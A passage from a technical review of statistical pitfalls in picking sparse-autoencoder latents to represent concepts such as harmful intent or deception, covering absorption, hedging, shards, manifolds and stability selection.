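Factor adjustment deals with correlation that comes from common causes. Many latents may rise and fall together because of the length of a prompt, its language or its format. Fan and colleagues assume that each variable is the sum of two parts, one driven by a few hidden factors that affect many variables and one specific to that variable. Their procedure has these steps:

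1. Estimate the hidden factors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the variables vary together most.
2. Subtract the factors' contribution from every variable.
3. Run the Lasso on what remains, including the factors as extra variables that carry no penalty.

In their design with equal correlations, one factor accounts for all the correlation between variables, and removing it lowers the irrepresentable quantity from 0.99 to about zero. In simulations, the procedure could recover the true model consistently where the Lasso and two related methods failed. They also report no loss when the variables were only weakly correlated to begin with.

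It would not help with x3, however, because the theory requires factors that affect a substantial share of all the variables, and a latent that overlaps with two others out of 16,384 isn't part of such a pattern. The method also assumes that the factors carry no information about the outcome beyond what the variables provide. A concept that is itself a common cause could violate this assumption. If harmful intent in a prompt raises hundreds of latents a little, the principal components may capture it as a factor, and the regression will then predict the label from that factor and select no latents. The researcher would learn something about how the model represents harmful intent, but would not get a latent for it.

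*High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compared seven methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios, with 100 to 300 examples and 500 to 4,000 variables. No method was best in every scenario. The adaptive Lasso was good at finding as many relevant variables as possible when correlations were weak or absent, and the elastic net, which mixes the Lasso and ridge penalties, was good at this when correlations were strong. Stability selection, which repeats the Lasso on random subsamples and keeps the variables it selects often, was best at keeping out irrelevant variables. Every simulated outcome came from a sparse linear model, so the data probably suited these methods better than concept labels would.

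## How strongly do a dictionary's features overlap and compete?

With enough data, a search for a single latent finds the right one if the concept has its own latent, but it may return a proxy if several latents share the concept. SAE training tends to spread concepts over several latents because its loss depends on accurate reconstruction with few active latents, not on whether each concept has a single latent.

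### Splitting

A text about algebra and a text about geometry produce slightly different activations. A small dictionary may represent both with one "mathematics" latent, with some error, while a larger one can use a separate, closer-fitting latent for each. Researchers call this splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the number of "San Francisco" latents rose from one to eleven as the dictionary grew.

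In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. In one dictionary, "starts with L" was split between two latents, one firing on lower-case "l" and the other on capital "L". To find such cases automatically, they trained k-sparse probes with increasing numbers of latents and counted a split whenever one extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised the score a lot for L but barely changed it for N.

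A person who keeps only one latent from this kind of split loses half the concept, though Chanin and colleagues regard the split as fairly harmless because both halves are easy to find. With finer splits, the right latents may not rank first. Suppose a concept is present in half of the examples, and eleven latents each fire on a different eleventh of the positive examples and never on a negative one. Each latent correlates only 0.22 with the label and has 54.5% accuracy. A loosely related latent that fires on 65% of the positive examples and 35% of the negative ones correlates 0.30 with the label and has 65% accuracy. A search for the single best latent would return the loosely related one, although the eleven narrow latents together would detect the concept perfectly.

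### Tests for canonical units

If larger dictionaries only added detail, researchers could train a big enough one and treat its latents as the model's real units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. The paper defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is made of smaller ones).

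Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how well the combined dictionary rebuilds activations. They applied it to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the closest match in the smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When the best match in a GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7, adding the latent tended to reduce the error, because the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Above 0.7, adding the latent tended to increase the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

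Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. A selection rule always returns a top latent, so if a dictionary has no latent for the concept, the rule will return a proxy.

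To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 units. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

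The sparsity penalty explains why such compounds form. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but two have to fire each time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one to fire, so it is sparser but has no latent for "blue" alone.

These results are strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, and somewhat weaker evidence that the latents in large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may well include something its listed parts don't capture. The experiments also covered only two models and no dictionary with millions of latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that the right dictionary size depends on the task, and suggest trying several. A developer looking for a deception latent therefore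 can't assume that a bigger dictionary will contain one that represents deception more faithfully.

### Absorption

A latent can also miss cases that its label implies it detects. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on many S-words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on that word instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the narrow latent takes over some of the cases that the broad one would otherwise detect.

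The arithmetic of the training loss shows why it happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation contains s + t. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Latents for s and t both fire at strength 1, which costs a penalty of 2λ.
- A single "short" latent with direction s + t fires at strength 1 and the S latent stays off. The direction has length √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

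A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent the token "short" with two latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S", or with a single "short" latent that also includes the "starts with S" direction. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss also penalises latent activity, so it favours the single latent. Using one latent adds no error on other inputs, because "short" always starts with S. Training similarly favours the single latent in SAEs that keep only the k largest latents, because it leaves room for another latent to be active.

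Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when one concept occurred only with another, the broader concept's latent stopped firing wherever the narrower concept was present.

They then checked that latent 1085 carries information about the word's first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a dense probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Switching latent 1085 off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

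Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the broad latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates. No latent matched the dense probe's F1 score.

When one latent is selected to represent a concept, absorption makes it miss cases systematically. A latent for harmful requests could fail on requests about nerve agents because the dictionary has a good latent for nerve agents. However, the evidence for absorption comes from spelling, where the specific feature always implies the general one. Nerve agents also come up in harmless requests, such as history homework, and a nerve-agent latent that always added the "harmful" direction would reconstruct those less accurately.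 Absorption may therefore be milder for safety concepts, but a developer would need test cases from each specific type of harm to find out.

Absorption also makes the statistical problem harder. The true support then contains the broad latent and every narrow latent that fires in its place on some inputs, so the irrepresentable condition can easily fail.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both concepts. When it has room for only one, the SAE mixes the other into the same latent. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error.

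Suppose concept B occurs only with concept A, in 20% of A's occurrences, and the dictionary has a latent for A alone. If the latent's direction is exactly A, the squared error is 1 when B occurs and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.20. If the direction also includes a fifth of B, the error falls to 0.64 when B occurs and rises to 0.04 when it doesn't, an average of 0.16. The impure latent has the lower loss, and a stronger sparsity penalty won't change this, because the impure latent fires no more often than the pure one.

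If B sometimes occurs without A, mixing B in can make the latent fire on B alone, which adds to the penalty. *Feature Hedging* found that a high penalty then removed the mixing in a toy model if the correlation was weak enough. A dictionary wide enough for both concepts also learned the right directions. When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the latent for one mixes in a negative amount of the other, and raising the penalty does not help.

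Allowing too few latents to fire has a similar effect. In a toy model with five concepts, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) set the number of active latents below the number of concepts typically present. Each latent then picked up a share of the concepts it was correlated with, with the same sign as the correlation. Widening the dictionary therefore does not fully fix the problem if the sparsity setting is wrong.

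Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts, so the amount of hedging in real dictionaries is hard to measure. A modified loss that removed hedging in toy models made no noticeable difference to SAEs trained on a language model, which we'd expect if real hedging is either severe or negligible.

A hedged latent responds partly to concepts that occur alongside the one it is taken to represent. If deception and role play often appear together in the training text, a "deception" latent may respond to both. It will then score well on labelled examples where the two also appear together, but falsely flag honest role play. The dictionary may not contain a purer latent to use instead.

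### Near-duplicates and shards

Some features overlap because they repeat each other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examined SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO, and counted the latents that fire together with their most similar latent on more than half of the inputs where either fires. It found around 1,700 for CLIP and around 700 for DINO, although most latents were quite distinct.

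Near-duplicate latents do little harm when the goal is to detect a concept, since either one will work. The Lasso may keep one and drop the other, but the choice is arbitrary, so a paper that reports "the" latent for a concept may be reporting one that performed only slightly better than another.

Two latents with similar directions are not necessarily near-duplicates in this sense. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs for language models and examined pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. On average, 21.5% of these pairs fired at largely separate places in the text, a pattern they call "sharding". In another 15.3%, one latent's firings lay largely inside the other's. In a dictionary for the small open model Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions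 have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output. Yet only seven of their firings coincided, out of 316 for one and 57 for the other.

A selection rule based on activations will treat the two shards as different latents and may return only one, missing the contexts the other covers. The problem is worst among the latents that matter most for reconstruction. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents that contribute the largest share of activation had 1.64 times as many close matches per latent as the average.

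### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts need more than one direction, unlike those discussed so far. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes of this kind, called manifolds, for concepts such as age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical "Wednesday" to the typical "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually. The model therefore appears to use the shape, which suggests that it isn't just an artefact of plotting the data.

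A circle lies in a plane, but because latents can't be negative, an SAE needs three directions, 120 degrees apart, to rebuild every point on it. Each of the three latents fires on four or five of the seven days of the week. Rotating all three directions by one day changes which days each latent fires on, but the reconstruction is exactly as good. Seven latents, one for each day, would also work. No fact determines which set is correct, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom is one reason retrained dictionaries differ.

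They describe three ways in which a dictionary can cover a manifold. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. In "shattering", each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap. In "dilution", many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches. To see which occurs in practice, they trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and rebuilt each manifold from a growing number of latents. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which points to dilution. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others followed the decade.

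When a concept is diluted across several latents along a curve, any single latent covers only part of the concept's range. Its neighbours on the curve also score almost as well, so a slightly different sample can change which latent is chosen. Harmfulness also comes in degrees. If a model represents it along a curve, a latent chosen on blatant requests may not fire on borderline ones, no matter how many blatant examples the researcher adds.

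### Sparse regression inside the SAE

Sparse regression enters the choice of a latent twice. A researcher may regress the concept label on the latents, but before that the SAE has already carried out something like a regression on every token. Given a dictionary with directions dᵢ, the ideal sparse description of an activation x consists of the numbers hᵢ that minimise

½‖x − Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

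This is a Lasso in which the activation is the outcome, the directions are the variables, and the activation's coordinates serve as the examples. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes an SAE's encoder as an attempt to approximate this Lasso's solution in a single step, because solving it separately for each token would take too long.

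The encoder computes each latent's value separately, so it can't reduce one latent when another already accounts for the same part of the activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder of this form cannot always find the correct sparse description, even when the directions are spread out well enough for a slower method to recover it.

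Overlapping directions make matters worse, because they make the solution itself unstable. Take two directions in a plane with a cosine similarity of 0.99, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.99, 0.141), and ignore the penalty:

| Activation | Weight on d₁ | Weight on d₂ | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.035) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.106) | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

The activations differ by 0.07, but the weights change by about 0.5 each, so the code moves ten times as far as the activation. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 on the first latent would flag one of these nearly identical activations and miss the other. A monitor that used the sum of the two latents would treat them alike.

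The available guarantees therefore require directions nearly at right angles to each other. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes this in its theory of when an SAE recovers the true concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that without such a condition, two encoders can share a fixed dictionary and reconstruct activations equally well, yet activate different latents on some inputs. It also proves that the latents' activations are almost fully determined if the directions that fire together are nearly at right angles, the reconstruction error is small, and the concepts occur in varied enough combinations.

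Real dictionaries meet this standard only in part. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the overlap between directions in a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 latents active per token. The median was 0.13 and the 90th percentile 0.31, but the maximum was 1.00, so some latents had practically the same direction. The guarantee that Bhalla and colleagues use for capturing a manifold requires every overlap to be below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the manifold's number of dimensions. That is 0.33 for a plane and 0.20 for three dimensions. This bound covers the worst case, so the encoding may still work when some overlaps exceed it. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained their SAEs without the usual measures against latents that never fire, and 88% of the latents in this dictionary never did. Published dictionaries may come closer to the standard.

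The regression inside the SAE depends on the angles between directions, but when a researcher regresses a label on latents, the result depends on how often the latents fire together on the labelled examples. The shards for "the" and "whose" point in similar directions but rarely fire together, while two latents at right angles may fire together on every harmful prompt. A table of cosine similarities therefore can't show whether the Lasso will find the right latents for a concept.

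### Mapping which latents depend on each other

A researcher can study overlap in firing by using the Lasso to predict each latent from others. This is the nodewise Lasso, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann analysed for networks. It links two latents if each helps predict the other after accounting for the remaining candidate predictors, so it filters out correlations that arise only through a third latent.

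An exploratory study applied this method to Gemma 2 27B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 131,000 latents and 200 activation samples per latent. The researcher screened the candidates by plain correlation, then ran the regressions, and repeated the procedure on 30 random resamples of web text. As a control, the researcher also repeated each run with every latent's activations shuffled separately, which destroys any real link between latents.

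| Resamples in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A link that appears in a single run is almost no evidence of a real connection, since chance alone would produce 96% as many. Requiring a link to appear in at least two runs cuts that share to about 3.5%. Links not counted in the last row may still be real. Over 5,000 links appeared in at least ten runs, where the control produced none, and 200 samples are too few to detect a weak link every time.

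The 302 most stable links connected 227 latents. Some formed small groups with an obvious grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", and many of the smallest groups seemed to be duplicates with similar directions. But across all the stable links, link strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that they could group the latents belonging to one manifold by which ones fired together, but not by how similar their directions were.

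The author presents the work as a proof of concept and gives several caveats. Latents' activations are not normally distributed, so the links only approximate true conditional dependence. The links also depend on the initial screening, so the map refines ordinary correlations and is not separate evidence. Stability here means that results hold on new samples from the same text collection, which doesn't show whether a latent reflects how the model works. The control used only one shuffle per run, and several settings still need tuning. The most stable groups mostly concern grammar, so the map offers little direct evidence about harm or deception.

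### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a measurement of the irrepresentable condition on SAE latents for a safety-relevant concept. Chaudhry and colleagues state that dictionaries for language models "necessarily" violate the condition, but they do not measure it. Their statement is also about regressing an activation on directions, not regressing a label on latents.

Checking the condition would take little compute. If five latents in a dictionary of 16,384 supposedly carry harmful intent, the check requires 16,379 small regressions on the labelled examples, one for each of the other latents.

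It is hard to know which five latents to start from, because the only way to find them is with a selection rule that may already have failed. A researcher could avoid this problem by choosing a few latents, computing an artificial label from their activations on real prompts, and checking whether the Lasso or a one-latent search recovers those latents. Repeating this over many choices would show how often real correlations between latents lead to the wrong pick, at least for concepts that do consist of a few latents.

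## Would the same feature be picked again from new data?

When two latents score almost equally well, the choice between them can depend on which labelled examples the researcher used. Researchers can measure how often the choice changes by rerunning the selection rule on different examples with the same dictionary.

### How often a close rival wins

Suppose that, across all the prompts a researcher might have collected, latent A correlates 0.60 with the label, latent B correlates 0.58, and the two latents correlate 0.90 with each other. A is the better predictor, but the researcher sees only the correlations in one sample. For normally distributed variables, the usual large-sample formula gives the difference between these two sample correlations a variance of about 0.127/n, where n is the number of examples. With 200 examples, the standard deviation is 0.025, which is more than the true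 gap of 0.02, and B has the higher correlation in about 21% of samples. With 1,000 examples, this falls to about 4%.

The overlap between A and B makes the ranking steadier, because sampling noise mostly moves both scores in the same direction. If A and B were uncorrelated, B would rank above A in about 39% of samples of 200.

These percentages are only a rough guide because they assume that latents are normally distributed, whereas most latents are zero on most inputs. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid that assumption. Suppose A and B give the same verdict on 90% of prompts, and A is right on 60% of the prompts where they disagree. In a sample of 200, they disagree on about 20 prompts, and only those affect the ranking. B gets more of them right in about 16% of samples and ties with A in another 6%.

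A dictionary contains many more than two candidates. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, analysed a simple model in which each variable has a true score, and the researcher sees that score plus independent noise and selects the variable with the highest observed score. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common, adding variables eventually makes the selection no better than a random draw. This does not happen with normal noise, provided that informative variables remain a fixed share of the total. A concept carried by five latents out of 16,384 hardly meets that condition. Heavy tails are also plausible for latents that fire rarely, because three or four prompts can determine such a latent's score. However, the noise in real scores is not independent across latents,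 so the model points to a risk but cannot be used to estimate its size.

### Stability selection

Few researchers can collect dozens of fresh datasets, so they resample the one they have. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, turned this into a general method:

1. Draw half of the labelled examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection rule on that half until it has picked q latents.
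3. Repeat with new random halves, typically 100 times.
4. For each latent, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of halves in which the rule picked it.
5. Keep every latent whose selection frequency is at least π, a threshold usually set between 0.6 and 0.9.

The selection rule can be the Lasso, the difference in mean activation, or any other method that returns a list. For a one-latent search, q is 1.

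Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on gene activity in 115 samples of a bacterium, with the rate of vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They left six promising genes alone and shuffled the other 4,082 across the samples, which turned those genes into noise but preserved their correlations with one another. A Lasso with a cross-validated penalty included 14 of the shuffled genes. Only three of the six intact genes stood out from the noise on the Lasso path, but at least four did in a plot of selection frequencies.

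The method can also return nothing. For A and B with 200 examples and π = 0.9, the normal approximation implies that A reaches the threshold in about 31% of datasets, B in about 2%, and neither in the remaining 67%. With 1,000 examples, A reaches it in about 69%. An empty result can occur because selections are split between two good latents, a problem that near-duplicate latents make worse, so it doesn't show that the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

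Werner objects to this strictness in *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022). In his experiments on noisy data with many variables, the method could return an empty model, and he warns that noise variables can be selected more often than relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, by contrast, found that results changed little across sensible thresholds. An empty result is a failure for a researcher who needs a working predictor, but for one trying to name *the* latent for a concept, it is a fair warning that the data do not single one out.

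### The bound on false picks

Stability selection also comes with a limit on the expected number of irrelevant variables, V, that pass the threshold. For p candidates and any π above one half,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

The bound rests on two assumptions. The selection rule must do no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant variables must be exchangeable, which in practice means that the rule is equally likely to pick any of them. Together, the assumptions imply that the rule picks a given irrelevant latent from a given half with probability at most q/p. The rest of the argument is short:

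1. Split the examples into two halves. The halves share no examples, so the rule picks that latent from both with probability at most (q/p)².
2. Repeat this with many splits. A latent with a selection frequency of 0.9 is missing from 10% of the halves, which can spoil at most 20% of the pairs. The rule must therefore have picked it from both halves in at least 80% of pairs, or 2π − 1 in general.
3. A share that averages at most (q/p)² can reach 2π − 1 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). This step is Markov's inequality.
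4. Adding up over at most p irrelevant latents gives the bound.

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with π = 0.9, keeping the bound at one false pick requires q² ≤ 0.8 × 16,384, so the rule may pick up to 114 latents from each half of the data. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) point out in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* that the proof depends on each subsample being half the data, and that larger subsamples would need a different bound.

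The count p should include only latents that the rule could have picked. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents from the previous section, 88% never fired. Counting every latent would allow 323 picks per half for one expected false pick, but only 112 are allowed when the dead latents are excluded. Shortlisting also reduces p. If a researcher first cuts the dictionary to 16 candidates and the rule then picks five from each half, the bound at π = 0.9 is about two false picks, which is a large share of a list of five.

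To avoid this, the resampling has to include the shortlisting. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a machine-learning system for studying DNA sequences, repeats its whole selection procedure on 100 half-samples, starting from the full pool of candidates each time. According to its documentation, the bound can exceed the number of candidates when there are about ten.

The bound also becomes useless if each run picks too many variables. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a framework for scientific machine learning, picks a variable whenever its importance exceeds the median for that run. That rule picks about half of all variables, so at π = 0.9 the bound would be about 31% of the candidates. How often each variable is picked can still help to rank the variables.

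### A correlated proxy escapes the bound

For a search that picks one latent from 16,384 (q = 1) with π = 0.9, the bound is only 0.00008 false picks. But this assumes that every wrong latent is noise, with a 1 in 16,384 chance of being picked. It doesn't account for wrong latents that correlate with the right ones, which are the ones researchers should worry about.

The earlier example, in which y = x1 + x2 and the irrelevant x3 correlates 0.6 with both, contains such a proxy. In half-samples of 100 normally distributed examples, x3 has the highest correlation with y more than 99% of the time, so it passes any usual threshold. The expected number of false picks is close to 1, about 13,000 times the bound. Both of the bound's assumptions fail, because x3 isn't interchangeable with the other irrelevant variables and the rule almost never picks a relevant one.

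Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, dropped both assumptions. Their version, complementary pairs stability selection, uses each random half of the data along with its complement, so 50 splits give 100 half-samples. They also changed the guarantee to limit the number of kept variables that have a *low selection probability*, meaning that the rule would pick them from a fresh half-sized dataset with probability at most θ. The usual choice of θ is q/p, the average selection probability over all variables. With p = 1,000 variables, q = 50 picks per half and a threshold of 0.6, the method keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these variables as a single run on half the data.

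The guarantee becomes tighter if the shares of pairs in which the rule picks a variable from both halves follow a distribution with a single peak. For 16,384 latents, 50 splits and π = 0.9, the rule can then pick 194 latents per half, rather than 114, for one expected error. Hofner and colleagues think this extra assumption generally holds in practice.

None of this screens out x3, because its high selection probability puts it outside the guarantee. In the milder case of A and B, the rule picks B from about 29% of fresh samples of 100. With θ = 1/16,384, the guarantee does not cover B either. Raising θ to 0.29 extends the guarantee to B, but the limit on the chance of keeping B is then about 10%, compared with the 2% that the normal approximation gives. The 10% limit is still useful, though much weaker than 0.00008.

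Hofner and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because a variable that the rule picks unusually often is hard to regard as noise. This is reasonable for detection, since a stable proxy may detect the concept well on similar data. But the argument doesn't support the claim that the model stores the concept in that latent.

### Randomised penalties and bootstrap samples

Resampling can guard better against proxies if it also varies the selection rule. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised Lasso does this by multiplying the penalty on each variable by a random factor, redrawn for every run. In the version they analyse, the factor is either 1 or 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1. They recommend an α between 0.2 and 0.8.

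With α = 0.5 and equal odds, each factor in the three-variable example is 1 or 2. Call the factors u1, u2 and u3. With unlimited data, the Lasso leaves x3 out when

0.6u1 + 0.6u2 ≤ u3

x3 is left out only when it draws a 2 and at least one of the others draws a 1, which happens in three draws out of eight. If λ is below 0.2, x1 and x2 are selected every time, compared with 62.5% of the time for x3. A 90% threshold therefore keeps only x1 and x2, the correct pair, whereas the ordinary Lasso selects all three variables at every such λ.

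Randomising the penalties does not help a search that can pick only one latent. The first variable to enter is the one with the largest covariance after division by its penalty factor, which is x3 in 62.5% of draws and x1 or x2 in the rest. Randomisation exposes a proxy only if the search can pick enough latents to include all those the proxy stands in for.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised Lasso can identify the variables with nonzero coefficients even when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that those coefficients are large enough and no small group of variables is too close to linearly dependent. In the vitamin data, with α = 0.2, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. But many dictionaries contain near-duplicate latents, which violate the requirement about linear dependence.

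Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*, runs the Lasso on many bootstrap samples, each of which draws n examples with replacement from the original n, and keeps only the variables that every run selects, which amounts to a threshold of π = 1. This works because, when the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the Lasso selects relevant variables almost every time but selects each irrelevant variable with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. An irrelevant variable is therefore unlikely to be selected in all 128 runs, the number Bach used in most of his simulations.

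In one simulation, Bach drew 1,000 examples of 16 variables, eight of them relevant, from a distribution that violated the irrepresentable condition. The Lasso did not select exactly the right eight at any penalty, but the Bolasso did over a range of penalties. The proof assumes a fixed number of variables and a growing sample, but a large dictionary with 200 prompts has many variables and few examples. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) extended the method to larger sets of variables with a two-step procedure.

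The penalty still matters a great deal. In the three-variable example, a fairly large λ selects only x3. With a reasonably large sample, this will happen in nearly every bootstrap run, so the intersection will also be x3. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that too large a penalty can let irrelevant variables into the Bolasso's selection, while the randomised Lasso would only miss some relevant ones.

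Bootstrap samples and half-samples can give similar results. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them several times, while a half-sample contains 50%, once each. An average computed from either varies around the full-sample average by about the same amount. Shah and Samworth found that the two gave very similar selection frequencies, though most of their proofs do not cover the bootstrap. However, *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports a simulation with independent, normally distributed variables in which bootstrap selection frequencies were biased estimates of how often the Lasso selected each variable in the original datasets. Repeated examples are especially a problem when cross-validation runs inside each bootstrap sample, because copies of one prompt can land in both the training and test sets.

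Half-samples avoid the repeats but have a different bias, because the rule is applied to only n/2 examples. For A and B, the rule picks A from 71% of fresh samples of 100 and 79% of fresh samples of 200. A researcher with 200 prompts who relies on the half-sample frequency will therefore somewhat underestimate how often the rule would pick A from new datasets of 200.

### A single number for stability

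A selection frequency describes a single latent. Comparing two selection rules is easier with one number for how much each rule's picks agree across resamples. Raw overlap is a poor choice because it rises with the length of the list. If a rule keeps 16 of 32 shortlisted latents at random, any two of its lists will share eight on average, which can be mistaken for moderate agreement.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures against five requirements, such as a correction for chance and the ability to handle lists of varying length. None met all five, so they built one that does. Let M be the number of resamples, Fⱼ the selection frequency of latent j, and k the average number of latents picked. The index is

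Φ = 1 − [M/(M − 1) × Σⱼ Fⱼ(1 − Fⱼ)] / [k(1 − k/p)]

The numerator measures how much the picks vary, and the denominator is the variation expected from random lists of the same lengths. Φ is 1 if every resample gives the same list and averages 0 if the picks are random. It equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, if each resample is treated as a rater that marks every latent as picked or not picked. Nogueira and colleagues use the usual benchmarks for kappa, so a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent.

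Suppose a rule picks one of 16,384 latents in each of 100 resamples, and it picks A 71 times and B 29 times. The sum Σⱼ Fⱼ(1 − Fⱼ) is 0.41 and Φ is 0.58, which falls in the middle band. When a rule picks a single latent from a large dictionary, Φ is roughly the probability that two resamples yield the same latent.

The method also gives a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 0.51 to 0.66. More resamples would narrow it, but they would all come from the same 200 prompts. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), which applies the index to data on microbes, describes separate datasets from the same population as the ideal way to measure stability. The index treats a swap between two near-duplicate features as complete disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020)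 compares alternatives that give credit for such swaps.

### Persistence checks on SAE latents

Some work on SAEs already checks whether a latent keeps its rank from one fit to the next. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil remarks at Californian council meetings. They put all latents on a common scale and shortlisted those with the largest difference in mean activation. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the shortlist, choosing the penalty by cross-validation, and ranked the latents by coefficient size.

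These coefficients depend on how many latents compete, so the researchers used shortlists of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 latents and ranked each latent by its median position across the fits. A latent that came third, first, second, ninth and second would have a median position of two. This favours latents that stay important when more latents are added, which is an advantage over a single fit.

However, the check does not cover the labelled examples. Feldman and colleagues do not describe resampling them, and each shortlist contains all the smaller ones, so if B beats A by chance in the sample, it may well do so in all five fits. The researchers also made the final choice by hand, reading published descriptions to keep latents that were both persistent and clearly related to the concept. This suits their purpose of finding promising text features for later experiments, but it makes the full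 procedure hard to repeat on 100 half-samples, because a person would have to read the descriptions each time.

The missing check would take little compute, because once the SAE has encoded the prompts, each half-sample needs only a new shortlist and a few small regressions.

### Prompts that share a template

All these methods assume that the examples are independent. Researchers often write prompts from templates, such as "How do I ___ without anyone noticing?", and fill the blank in different ways. Prompts from one template share their wording, length and tone, so they also share much of whatever makes a latent fire.

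If a researcher has 200 prompts, made from 20 templates with ten versions each, and draws half-samples by choosing individual prompts at random, more than 98% of the half-samples will include all 20 templates. A latent that responds to a quirk of those templates can therefore reach a selection frequency near 100%, though its frequency might be far lower with 20 new templates.

If half the variation in how strongly a prompt favours A over B comes from its template, the standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 200 prompts to the equivalent of about 36 independent ones. The weaker latent would then be picked in about 37% of new datasets instead of 21%. Writing a hundred versions of each template would barely help, because there would still be only 20 templates.

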